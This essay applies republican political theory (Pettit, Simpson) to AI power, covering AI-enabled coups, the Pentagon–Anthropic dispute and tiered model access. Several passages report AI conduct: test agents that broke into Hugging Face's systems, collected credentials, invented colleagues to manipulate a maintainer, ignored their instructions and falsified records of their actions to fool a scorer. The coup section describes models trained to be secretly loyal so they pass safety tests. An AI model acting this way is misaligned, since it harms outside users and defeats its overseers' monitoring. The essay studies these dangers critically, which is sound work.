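An AI system could be an agent in Pettit's sense without dominating anybody, if it had no power over people. Bales starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent, and it would be strange to say that he disempowers them. Bales calls power over someone "domination" if it is illegitimate, even if its holder never uses it. He leaves open what makes it illegitimate, though he thinks one factor is whether the holder could use it without regard to the interests of those subject to it.

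The Hugging Face agents gained control of machines, not people. The agent in the British test tried to get a man to do something he otherwise wouldn't have done, which would have been power over him in Dahl's sense, but it failed. The British incident therefore came closer to domination, although it did less damage.

Pettit's idea of interference is broader than Dahl's idea of power, because someone who takes or alters what people have stored on a server can remove or replace their options without making them do anything. But Pettit counts domination as a wrong only when it affects natural persons and their basic liberties. Hugging Face is a company, and it cut off the intruders' access on July 13, after they had held power over its employees and users for only a few days, so if this was domination, it was slight.

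Bales is mostly concerned with a much larger scenario, in which AI systems come to outnumber people, surpass them in many fields, and control important military and economic systems. He thinks it is relatively clear that these AI systems would dominate people in the sense of holding illegitimate power, whether or not they used it. He distinguishes domination from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to get food and shelter and make a good life, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

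The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that some will choose actions because they promote a goal, and power helps with almost any goal, so many of these systems will try to get it. In the Hugging Face incident, a small example of this, OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The incident doesn't illustrate the more frightening idea that such systems would seek ever more power. According to METR, the attack faded partly because many runs ended and partly because the agents weren't finding anything that helped them fool the scorer. Bales himself guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

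### The developer, the system or the weather

If Hugging Face's staff wanted to complain of domination, they might say that OpenAI dominated them through its agents, or that the agents themselves dominated them. They might instead say that nobody dominated them and that the agents were a hazard, like a storm, that somebody should have guarded against.

Blaming the developer works well when a system does what its owner wants. A landlord who sends a bailiff still has power over the tenant, and an employer who uses software to fire people still has power over them. But OpenAI had not directed the attack and didn't know about it until it was over. Pettit holds that interference must be knowing, so on his account OpenAI did not interfere with Hugging Face.

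OpenAI did have another kind of power, though. Pettit says that people hold dominating power if they are in a position to treat others' interests with "negligent indifference." OpenAI alone decided which safeguards to apply to its tests. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The people whose systems were exposed had no say in OpenAI's choice of safeguards and no way of knowing about it, and a republican can object to that even when no harm results.

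The claim that the system itself dominates fits the Hugging Face case better than it may first seem, because the agents come close to meeting Pettit's conditions. It also implies that an AI system with unchecked power over people would dominate them even if its aims were excellent, as a kindly master does. Many people who work on AI safety would find this unwelcome, since they mostly hope to prevent misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow as arguing that people should want to avoid AI domination even when the AI could interfere with them but never does.

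OpenAI's response to the incident combines external checks with training. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and extending its monitoring, which both check the system from outside. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions. Training affects only how the system chooses to behave, which republicans would normally class as self-restraint. It might someday disable a system from within, like Pettit's deep neurosis, but it evidently hadn't by July. One model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. Some agents on the message board refused to take part, but over 90 percent of those established there before the attack joined it.

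The checks that restrain human dominators, such as an employer's fear of a lawsuit or a bad reputation, also do little to restrain such a system. The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but METR found that whenever they explained why, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, never the people at OpenAI. They seem to have been indifferent to human disapproval, although their makers could shut them down, which no court can do to an employer.

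If the agents are a hazard, we need not decide whether software has a will, and the victims can complain to the state as a bystander, as the clinic's patients could. But OpenAI was more than a bystander. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and the leaders who handled the security incident on July 5 did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. AISI likewise admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

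The comparison with weather also fails because a storm doesn't look for another way in after somebody repairs the levee. A tiger in a private zoo is a better comparison because it pursues its prey flexibly and its keeper is responsible for the fence. A tiger might even count as an agent on Pettit's definition, yet few republicans would say that it dominates the neighbors, perhaps because it doesn't know that they have choices it could interfere with. The agent that invented colleagues to win over a maintainer was more like a con man than a tiger. It was trying to influence his judgment, which it could do only by representing him, accurately or not, as someone who makes decisions.

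These answers conflict less than they appear to. Swimmers bullied by lifeguards can complain about both the lifeguards and the council that gave them their power. In the 2026 incidents, only the complaint against the people who ran the tests has practical consequences, and it holds whether or not software can be an agent. Treating the system itself as a dominator makes a practical difference in two situations, when nobody can shut it down and when it runs a hospital or police force very well but nobody can overrule it. Neither has yet arisen on any scale. Someone who sees AI only as a hazard has no reason to object to the second until the system makes a mistake.

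### Closed laboratories and the source of the danger

None of the models in these incidents were available to download. OpenAI and Anthropic had built them, and OpenAI's own researchers and a government institute with special access were running them. Limiting the strongest models to a few organizations did not keep other people safe from them. AISI similarly concludes that harm can come from capable agents used in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

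In some respects, concentration made things worse. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure, which few other organizations could afford to do, and the message board depended on many of them running at once. The models were also less restrained inside the company than outside it. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test. Testers need to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the few organizations that hold the strongest models will regularly run them in their most dangerous form.

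Concentration helped a good deal once someone noticed the break-ins. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, and GitHub helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, which worked because there were no copies elsewhere. Observers outside OpenAI had thought the agents were looking for answers to the test, and METR could correct this only because OpenAI still had records of the agents' reasoning. A criminal who ran a similar swarm on downloaded models would keep no such records for investigators, and nobody could withdraw the criminal's copy. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

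The centralizer can fairly claim this as an advantage, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI invited METR in, set the dates that the investigation would cover, and kept the right to remove any non-public information. METR couldn't question the main model, which was already locked away, and was not allowed to examine how OpenAI had responded to the incident or whether the safeguards worked. METR also says it was aware while drafting that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It praises OpenAI's openness and stands by its findings, and there is no reason to doubt either. Still, Hugging Face got an independent account of why it had been attacked because the company responsible chose to allow one. How far the public rules adopted in 2026 take that choice away from developers is a separate matter.

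## One government controlling the strongest AI

Outsiders could not have learned why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had not given METR access. People who dislike depending on a company in this way sometimes propose that a government should build and hold the strongest models. That would shift much of the companies' power to a state that already has police, courts and an army. Republican theorists would ask whether citizens could still control such a state.

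### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control of the strongest AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a startup, and expected the American government to take charge within a few years, much as it had with the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The United States hasn't adopted the plan, and companies still build the country's strongest models.

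One argument for a single government project is that it would face less pressure to race. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because a careful developer that stops alone falls behind. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could stop to repair a dangerous model without losing ground at home. It would still have foreign competitors, and the research organization Forethought warned in a 2024 essay that merging American efforts might prompt China to speed up. How much a government would use its lead to be cautious depends on why it wants the lead.

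Supporters also expect better security. Few companies can defend their models against a determned foreign intelligence service, whereas a government can keep models in guarded buildings and vet everyone who works there. But governments lose secrets too. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and within weeks attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

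The last safety reason is that with fewer holders, fewer people could misuse a model, release it or lose control of it. Of the safety reasons, this one best fits the republican worry about private domination. But having fewer holders doesn't remove the danger from inside a laboratory, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a closed one. A secret government laboratory might be harder to investigate than OpenAI was.

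A state can already buy AI from companies, but owning the only project would give it a tool that no newspaper, opposition party or court could match. The state already holds tax, travel and health records on most people but has lacked the staff to read them all together, which AI could do. If people came to need a frontier model to earn a living, the state could cut them off, and they would have no other supplier. No company could refuse to let officials use the model as they wished.

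### Equal control over the state

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit asks what could morally justify a state's monopoly of power over its citizens. He rejects the answer that the state brings them benefits, such as order and good laws, and the answer that expert and virtuous people run it. His main example against both is a benevolent dictator, who might supply the benefits and the virtue while everyone lived at his mercy. Pettit quotes Algernon Sidney, an English republican of the 1600s, who considered even the servant of "the best and gentlest man" a slave.

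Pettit himself answers that a state is legitimate if it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. This requires citizens to share equally in imposing a discipline that controls what the state does in their name, but it doesn't require each citizen to consent to the state or the people to command it like an employee. The equal share protects each citizen from the others as well as from officials, because anyone with a larger share would have power over the rest.

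The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points to another condition in Pettit's 2012 book, that citizens' influence must not depend on the government's permission. If a government could cancel elections whenever it liked but chose not to, people would vote only because it let them. Pettit therefore ultimately relies on the people's readiness to resist, through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution, and on the government's reluctance to provoke them.

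Pettit also has a test for this, based on how people on the losing side can view a decision. Suppose the state builds a prison near your house. You can regard the decision as tough luck if citizens control the state properly, but otherwise you have reason to wonder whether someone in power wanted to harm you or your neighborhood.

The traditional way to meet the standard is what republicans call a mixed constitution, which divides power among several authorities that check one another and exposes all of them to elections and public challenge. Aschenbrenner argued similarly that American constitutional checks have a long record and that startups have nothing comparable. He was right about the record, but those checks have always worked under governments that needed many people to get anything done.

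### Why rulers have needed other people

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a despot could drive his subjects like animals but had to persuade his own guards. Governments fear resistance because they depend on people, and AI could reduce that dependence in several ways.

The first concern is that a government with the strongest AI could use force without relying on soldiers who might refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers can hesitate because they have relatives in the crowd or because they expect to be held responsible later. An autonomous weapon has neither reason to hesitate, and it will fire on whoever its controller selects unless its makers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

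Officials have sometimes refused to do what a leader wanted. When Wolfgang Kapp's followers seized Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In 1972 the head of the American tax agency declined to audit the people on a list of President Nixon's enemies. If AI systems could draft decrees, run payrolls and select people for audit, a ruler would depend on fewer people who could refuse.

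Watching a population used to take an enormous staff. By 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. Any of them might talk or lose faith in the regime. An AI model can transcribe and summarize everyone's calls without relying on human listeners who might have such doubts.

Governments have also had to bargain with the people whose taxes they need. Political scientists have long argued that rulers with oil revenue can more easily neglect their citizens. If AI came to produce most of a country's income, a government could likewise fund itself from a few data centers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served people partly because they depended on them, and that people could lose this influence without anyone plotting to take it.

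If all this happened, elections and courts might carry on as before. But the government would no longer have much to fear from ignoring them, so citizens would influence it only as long as it allowed them to. On Pettit's definition, domination would begin as soon as the rulers had this power and knew it, even if they never used it. Until someone builds and deploys the systems, citizens are only in danger of domination.

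AI could strengthen citizens too. A local reporter could use it to go through a budget that nobody has time to read, and an opposition party could use it to organize cheaply. This argument is weaker under a single project, because the state would keep the best systems for itself or decide who could use them. Pettit also holds that a legitimate system must leave room for civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law and accept the punishment to show that they think the law is wrong. A state that could use AI to detect every planned sit-in and close the road beforehand would leave little room for it.

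### Coups with few plotters

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), describes three ways advanced AI could let one person or a tiny group seize power, even in an established democracy.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him, so he would not need human supporters. The head of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to him. The model would pass its safety tests, go into military use and later act for him. Because AI systems help to build their successors, later models might inherit the loyalty. A few people with sole access to AI systems with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion could also build up their power until they were able to take over.

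A single national project makes each route easier. One chain of command would decide whom the systems obey. No rival laboratory would have models good enough to detect a secret loyalty, and no one outside the project would have the insiders' capabilities. The report recommends that developers write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the strongest systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

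*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that institutions adopt powerful technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If so, a president couldn't quietly replace an army with AI, and people would have years to notice and object. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a replacement would be sudden. But the paper sets military AI aside as needing its own analysis, and a slow replacement would be just as damaging if each step seemed reasonable to officials at the time.

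Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take almost the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system do what its makers want. On that view, a plotter who relied on such a system would lose control of it along with everybody else. The Hugging Face agents lend this some support, since they ignored their instructions when doing so served their goal. But a coup would only need systems that are reliable enough for a few days, not superintelligence, and a plotter might wrongly believe he had them.

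In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coup plotters usually succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, rather than by fighting, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. If so, a plotter may not need AI that could replace every soldier, since convincing forged broadcasts might work as well. Units with their own AI systems, which could check whether an order was genuine, would then be a real protection against a coup.

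One of the report's remedies is to give several groups access to superhuman hacking tools. This protects against a coup by any one of them, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse the tools, which is a risk that advocates of a single project want to avoid.

### Whether a strong people is a threat to each person

Simpson argues that republicans would still have a problem even if the people kept their power to resist, because a people strong enough to check its government is also strong enough to overpower any one of its members.

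Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two masters can interfere with the slave if they act together, but none can do so alone. In one version, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to join him. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind. In the other version, all three are kindly. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because the slave would be wise to keep on good terms with all three, and nothing restrains them except their own good intentions, which Pettit says are never enough.

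Simpson adds a realistic case in which a young Dalit man in rural India draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Mobs once lynched people for this, but every villager has now sincerely given up caste prejudice, so he no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed. By Pettit's standard they still dominate him, because together they could attack him tomorrow. Since everybody lives among people who could gang up on them, Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible for anyone, including kings and presidents.

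The natural reply is that the villagers are not an agent. Each alone can do little to a strong young man with a knife, and they have no joint plan. Frank Lovett and Pettit defended this kind of answer in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their 2018 reply to Simpson. On their view, the villagers are like the racists in Pettit's café who don't know one another's minds. The villagers could come to dominate the young man but don't yet.

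Simpson anticipated something like this. If scattered people have no power over the Dalit until they coordinate, it seems they have no power over the government either. Pettit needs to count the people's unorganized readiness to resist as a real check on the government, so he can't dismiss the same unorganized ability when it threatens an individual.

Republicans can answer that it is easier for people to coordinate against a government than against a neighbor. Lovett and Sean Ingham later argued that whether many people can act together depends on what they expect of one another. When a government cancels an election, everyone sees the same breach of a well-known rule, and strangers can expect one another to object. Millions of people have no such signal to turn on one law-abiding neighbor, and the law punishes those who try. The answer works less well for members of a hated minority, because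 prejudice also shapes what people expect of one another. Simpson's conclusion that freedom depends on civic virtue seems right about them.

AI would change both sides of this argument. A government with loyal AI systems could ignore the crowd and find the organizers before they reached one another. A faction with its own AI agents might coordinate against a minority much faster than a mob does. So the republican answer relies on a difference in difficulty that depends partly on technology.

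### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, a private AI company, fought in public over who sets the limits on military AI. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for that version permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

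In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal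 determination on March 3.

The government argued partly from principle, with Hegseth saying that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Joel Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. He argues that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. The government also cited a security risk. A four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and that the company had become hostile in the press.

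Republicans should take the principle seriously, because nobody elected Amodei and a company with a veto over the army would hold private power over a public function. But Anthropic had no such veto. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model it had delivered. The two limits were terms in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

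The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, and the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to order the contractors' boycott.

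The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the other case on September 25 and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. It relied on a 2018 procurement law, which it read as not requiring a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the statute in her case. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency, and the danger of a refusal in combat. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

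On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

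By Pettit's standard, the result is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum was interference in Pettit's sense, because it attached a ruinous penalty to a choice the company was entitled to make. A court outside his control stopped much of it within a month, which is how a mixed constitution should work. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to fight. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

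The people with the most at stake in the two limits were not parties to either case. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement in wartime. It did not weigh the interests of Americans whose messages the Pentagon might someday analyze. The courts have been deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and have not settled what it may do with AI. A company's contract protected citizens poorly, because the company could have dropped the terms at any time. If Congress put the same limits into law, citizens could hold the Pentagon to them whoever supplied the model.

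Having several suppliers also protected people less than one might expect. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Forethought sensibly wants governments to use several suppliers so that no single developer can plant a secret loyalty, but this also means the government loses little when any one supplier refuses.

Forethought also wants models that will not help anyone seize power. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted Anthropic's built-in restrictions on Claude as a ground for excluding it. The ruling concerned tasks that the Pentagon considers authorized, and nobody has suggested that these include a coup. Still, a model would have to judge an order illegal before refusing it on that ground, and a commander who disagreed could now describe the refusal as a supply chain risk.

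A single national project would have avoided the quarrel. There would have been no contract to publish, and no outside supplier that could refuse and had billions of dollars in revenue to lose and lawyers to defend it. Some engineers might have objected, but the government could have replaced them, and the public might never have heard about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the strong president

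On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force coordinates federal dealings with AI companies and other groups. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role, so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027, counting from the announcement. The force is very different from a national project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the government isn't presenting it as a regulator either.

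Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the force will review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. A republican would welcome that, since people can't contest what they never hear about. But the force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. It therefore lacks the independence to check the executive's own use of AI.

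Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that, in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, Clayton gave the government's main reason for wanting to be first. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, arguing that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. This gives some reason to doubt that a national project would race less, since the officials who would probably oversee one already want to keep the lead and seem unlikely to use it to pause.

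In September, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In support, his administration argues that tighter rules could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology. Days before he announced the force, he obtained a voluntary promise from leading AI companies to police themselves.

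The most charitable reading of the remark is that companies need somebody above them, and that an elected president is a better master than an unelected founder. Voters can punish a president's party, while most people have no vote at Meta. But the remark also clearly relies on a justification that Pettit rejects, in which a ruler's ability takes the place of other people's control. A strong and smart president might use AI wisely, but citizens would be relying on him and his successor to have those qualities. The Constitution also bars Trump from standing for another term, so he has less to fear from voters than most presidents. Pettit asks for courts, legislators, officials and ordinary people who could stop a president who was neither strong nor smart.

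## Restricting only the most dangerous models

People who worry about open-weight models usually want to restrict the few that could do the most damage and leave the rest open. Most don't want one government to own all the strongest AI. A republican can see the attraction, because this might reduce private domination without creating a single holder of power whom nobody can resist. But whoever decides which models are too dangerous for the public, and who may use them anyway, also has power over others, and the rules governments have made so far differ a great deal in who can check that power.

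### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains small models whose abilities developers deliberately limit. Anyone may download these models and use them anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and business. People could download some of its weaker models, perhaps under a license that forbids certain uses. To use the stronger ones, they would have to register, prove who they are and accept monitoring.

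Tier 3 holds models at or near the frontier, for work in fields such as defense, aviation and finance. Only vetted organizations could use these models, through a service that records each organization's activity and can cut off its access. Developers could not publish the weights. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling above Tier 3, a level of capability that nobody should build.

A regulator would assign each system a tier based on its capabilities, its autonomy, how serious a failure would be in its field, and the developer's stated purpose and safety evidence. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies. A moderately capable model would therefore move toward Tier 3 if it could acquire resources or start copies of itself, and a developer couldn't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

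If someone shows that a model's safeguards can be removed, the regulator may move the model up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. This rule would affect open-weight models most. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A regulator who tests a published model therefore learns little about the versions other people will make from it.

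Toh and Jain also put the scheme into a formula. X is the breadth of access to a system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). X may not exceed a limit B, which falls as the system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential, and rises as the developer demonstrates safety. In one version, B is the widest access at which the expected harm stays below a tolerance, R_max. Toh and Jain give no value for R_max. The regulator chooses it, and so could open or close almost any model by changing that one number.

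They also don't settle whether the threshold for Tier 3 should rise as models improve. If Tier 3 means models close to the best of the day, a model would leave it once newer ones overtook it, although it could still do everything that had made it dangerous. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so the restriction might amount to a short delay. If Tier 3 instead means any model above a fixed level of danger, ordinary models will keep entering it as they improve, and the regulator will end up controlling access to most of them. Toh and Jain lean toward a fixed level, since they want tests of dangerous abilities to matter most at the boundary, but a fixed level would also give the regulator more power every year.

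Toh and Jain would rather have independent evaluation bodies assign the tiers than leave it to developers, whose judgments nobody verifies, or to legislators, who are slow. Internationally, they want a standards body for AI access comparable to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical protocols for the internet. The comparison is weak because nobody needs the task force's permission to go online, whereas a tier regulator would decide who gets access. The regulator would audit developers, but Toh and Jain don't say who would audit the regulator or how a researcher it rejects could appeal. They concede that their scheme concentrates capability among fewer people and organizations, and hope that a broad Tier 2 and access for outside researchers will limit this drawback.

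### A framework from an open-weight developer

A second scheme comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only open-weight models whose abilities approach the frontier in dangerous fields. Developers would publish green-zone models, release yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red-zone models.

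Developers would judge a model by what a well-funded team could get out of it after removing the safeguards, so an open model would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They would also compare the model with what people can already get, because one that offers only what is easily available elsewhere adds little risk. This comparison sensibly addresses a weakness in the argument for centralization, whose advocates tend to count every download as new power. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases.

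The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses it when the combination of where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do outpaces society's resilience. So the same model might be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable once hospitals have repaired their systems. Tse and colleagues write of the resilience of "the receiving society," but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that judged the threshold by a well-protected society would expose people in poorer countries to harm, and they have no say in the decision.

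Their most attractive suggestion for a republican is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Stripping a model's safeguards cannot restore knowledge the model never had. Studies they cite found that models trained on filtered data resisted tampering far better than models made safe after training, with no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering makes everyone who downloads the model less dangerous without giving anyone the power to choose who may have it. However, a user can still give the model the missing information, and filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

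Toh and Jain give the decision to a public body, while Tse and colleagues mostly leave it to the developer. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but this was self-restraint, like Anthropic's safety policy, because Z.ai alone decided how much time defenders got and nobody could have made it wait longer. They do want outside audits of models that surpass the closed frontier, but open models still trail it, so the audits would not yet apply to them.

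Other writers want similar tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for instance, would let developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. The hard part of all these schemes is deciding who judges the evidence.

### The rules of 2026

No government has adopted either scheme, but several have made narrower rules. On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They endorsed internal controls on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, a team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments.

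*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by someone who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the American committee that reviews foreign investment, points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use the word "will" only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards. So the pact gives the government no new power over the companies, and a company that dislikes its auditor can presumably find another. The pact may give the companies themselves some power. If six of the largest write the standards together, customers and legislators may come to expect smaller developers to meet them too, though those developers had no part in writing them.

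In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. The Japanese trade outlet クラウド Watch reported in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) that the reviews leave out open-weight models.

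If that is right, the government tests closed models, which developers can still withdraw after release, but not open models, which they can't. This is partly defensible because the strongest models are closed, and testing them shows what open models may do some months later. But the warning is of limited use if nobody can delay the open release. The officials who run the tests also learn early what unreleased models can do. Developers may refuse to take part, though one that had watched the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might not feel free to. The public can't read the rules, so it can't judge whether officials treat developers fairly under them.

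Washington has also used much blunter power over closed models. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials gave no detailed public explanation. More than 100 security experts asked them to relent because defenders needed the models too.

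The government later reversed the order, but the law and security site Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust and notes that even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use open weights. Customers abroad had depended on both Anthropic and the American government for access, and had no vote in either. The episode also shows why governments are tempted to regulate closed models first, because this order took only one letter to one company.

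Illinois requires audits by law, while the accord leaves them voluntary. Legal backing gives an auditor some power over a developer, and courts can check the officials who enforce the law. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Companies have long hired the accountants who examine their books, and after Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to supervise those accountants. AI auditors may need similar supervision. An audit can also examine a developer's work before it publishes a model, but not what other people later do with the copies.

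The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fines, and an elected parliament helped write the Act. These checks are closer to what republican theorists ask for than anything in Washington, although European voters control the Commission only indirectly.

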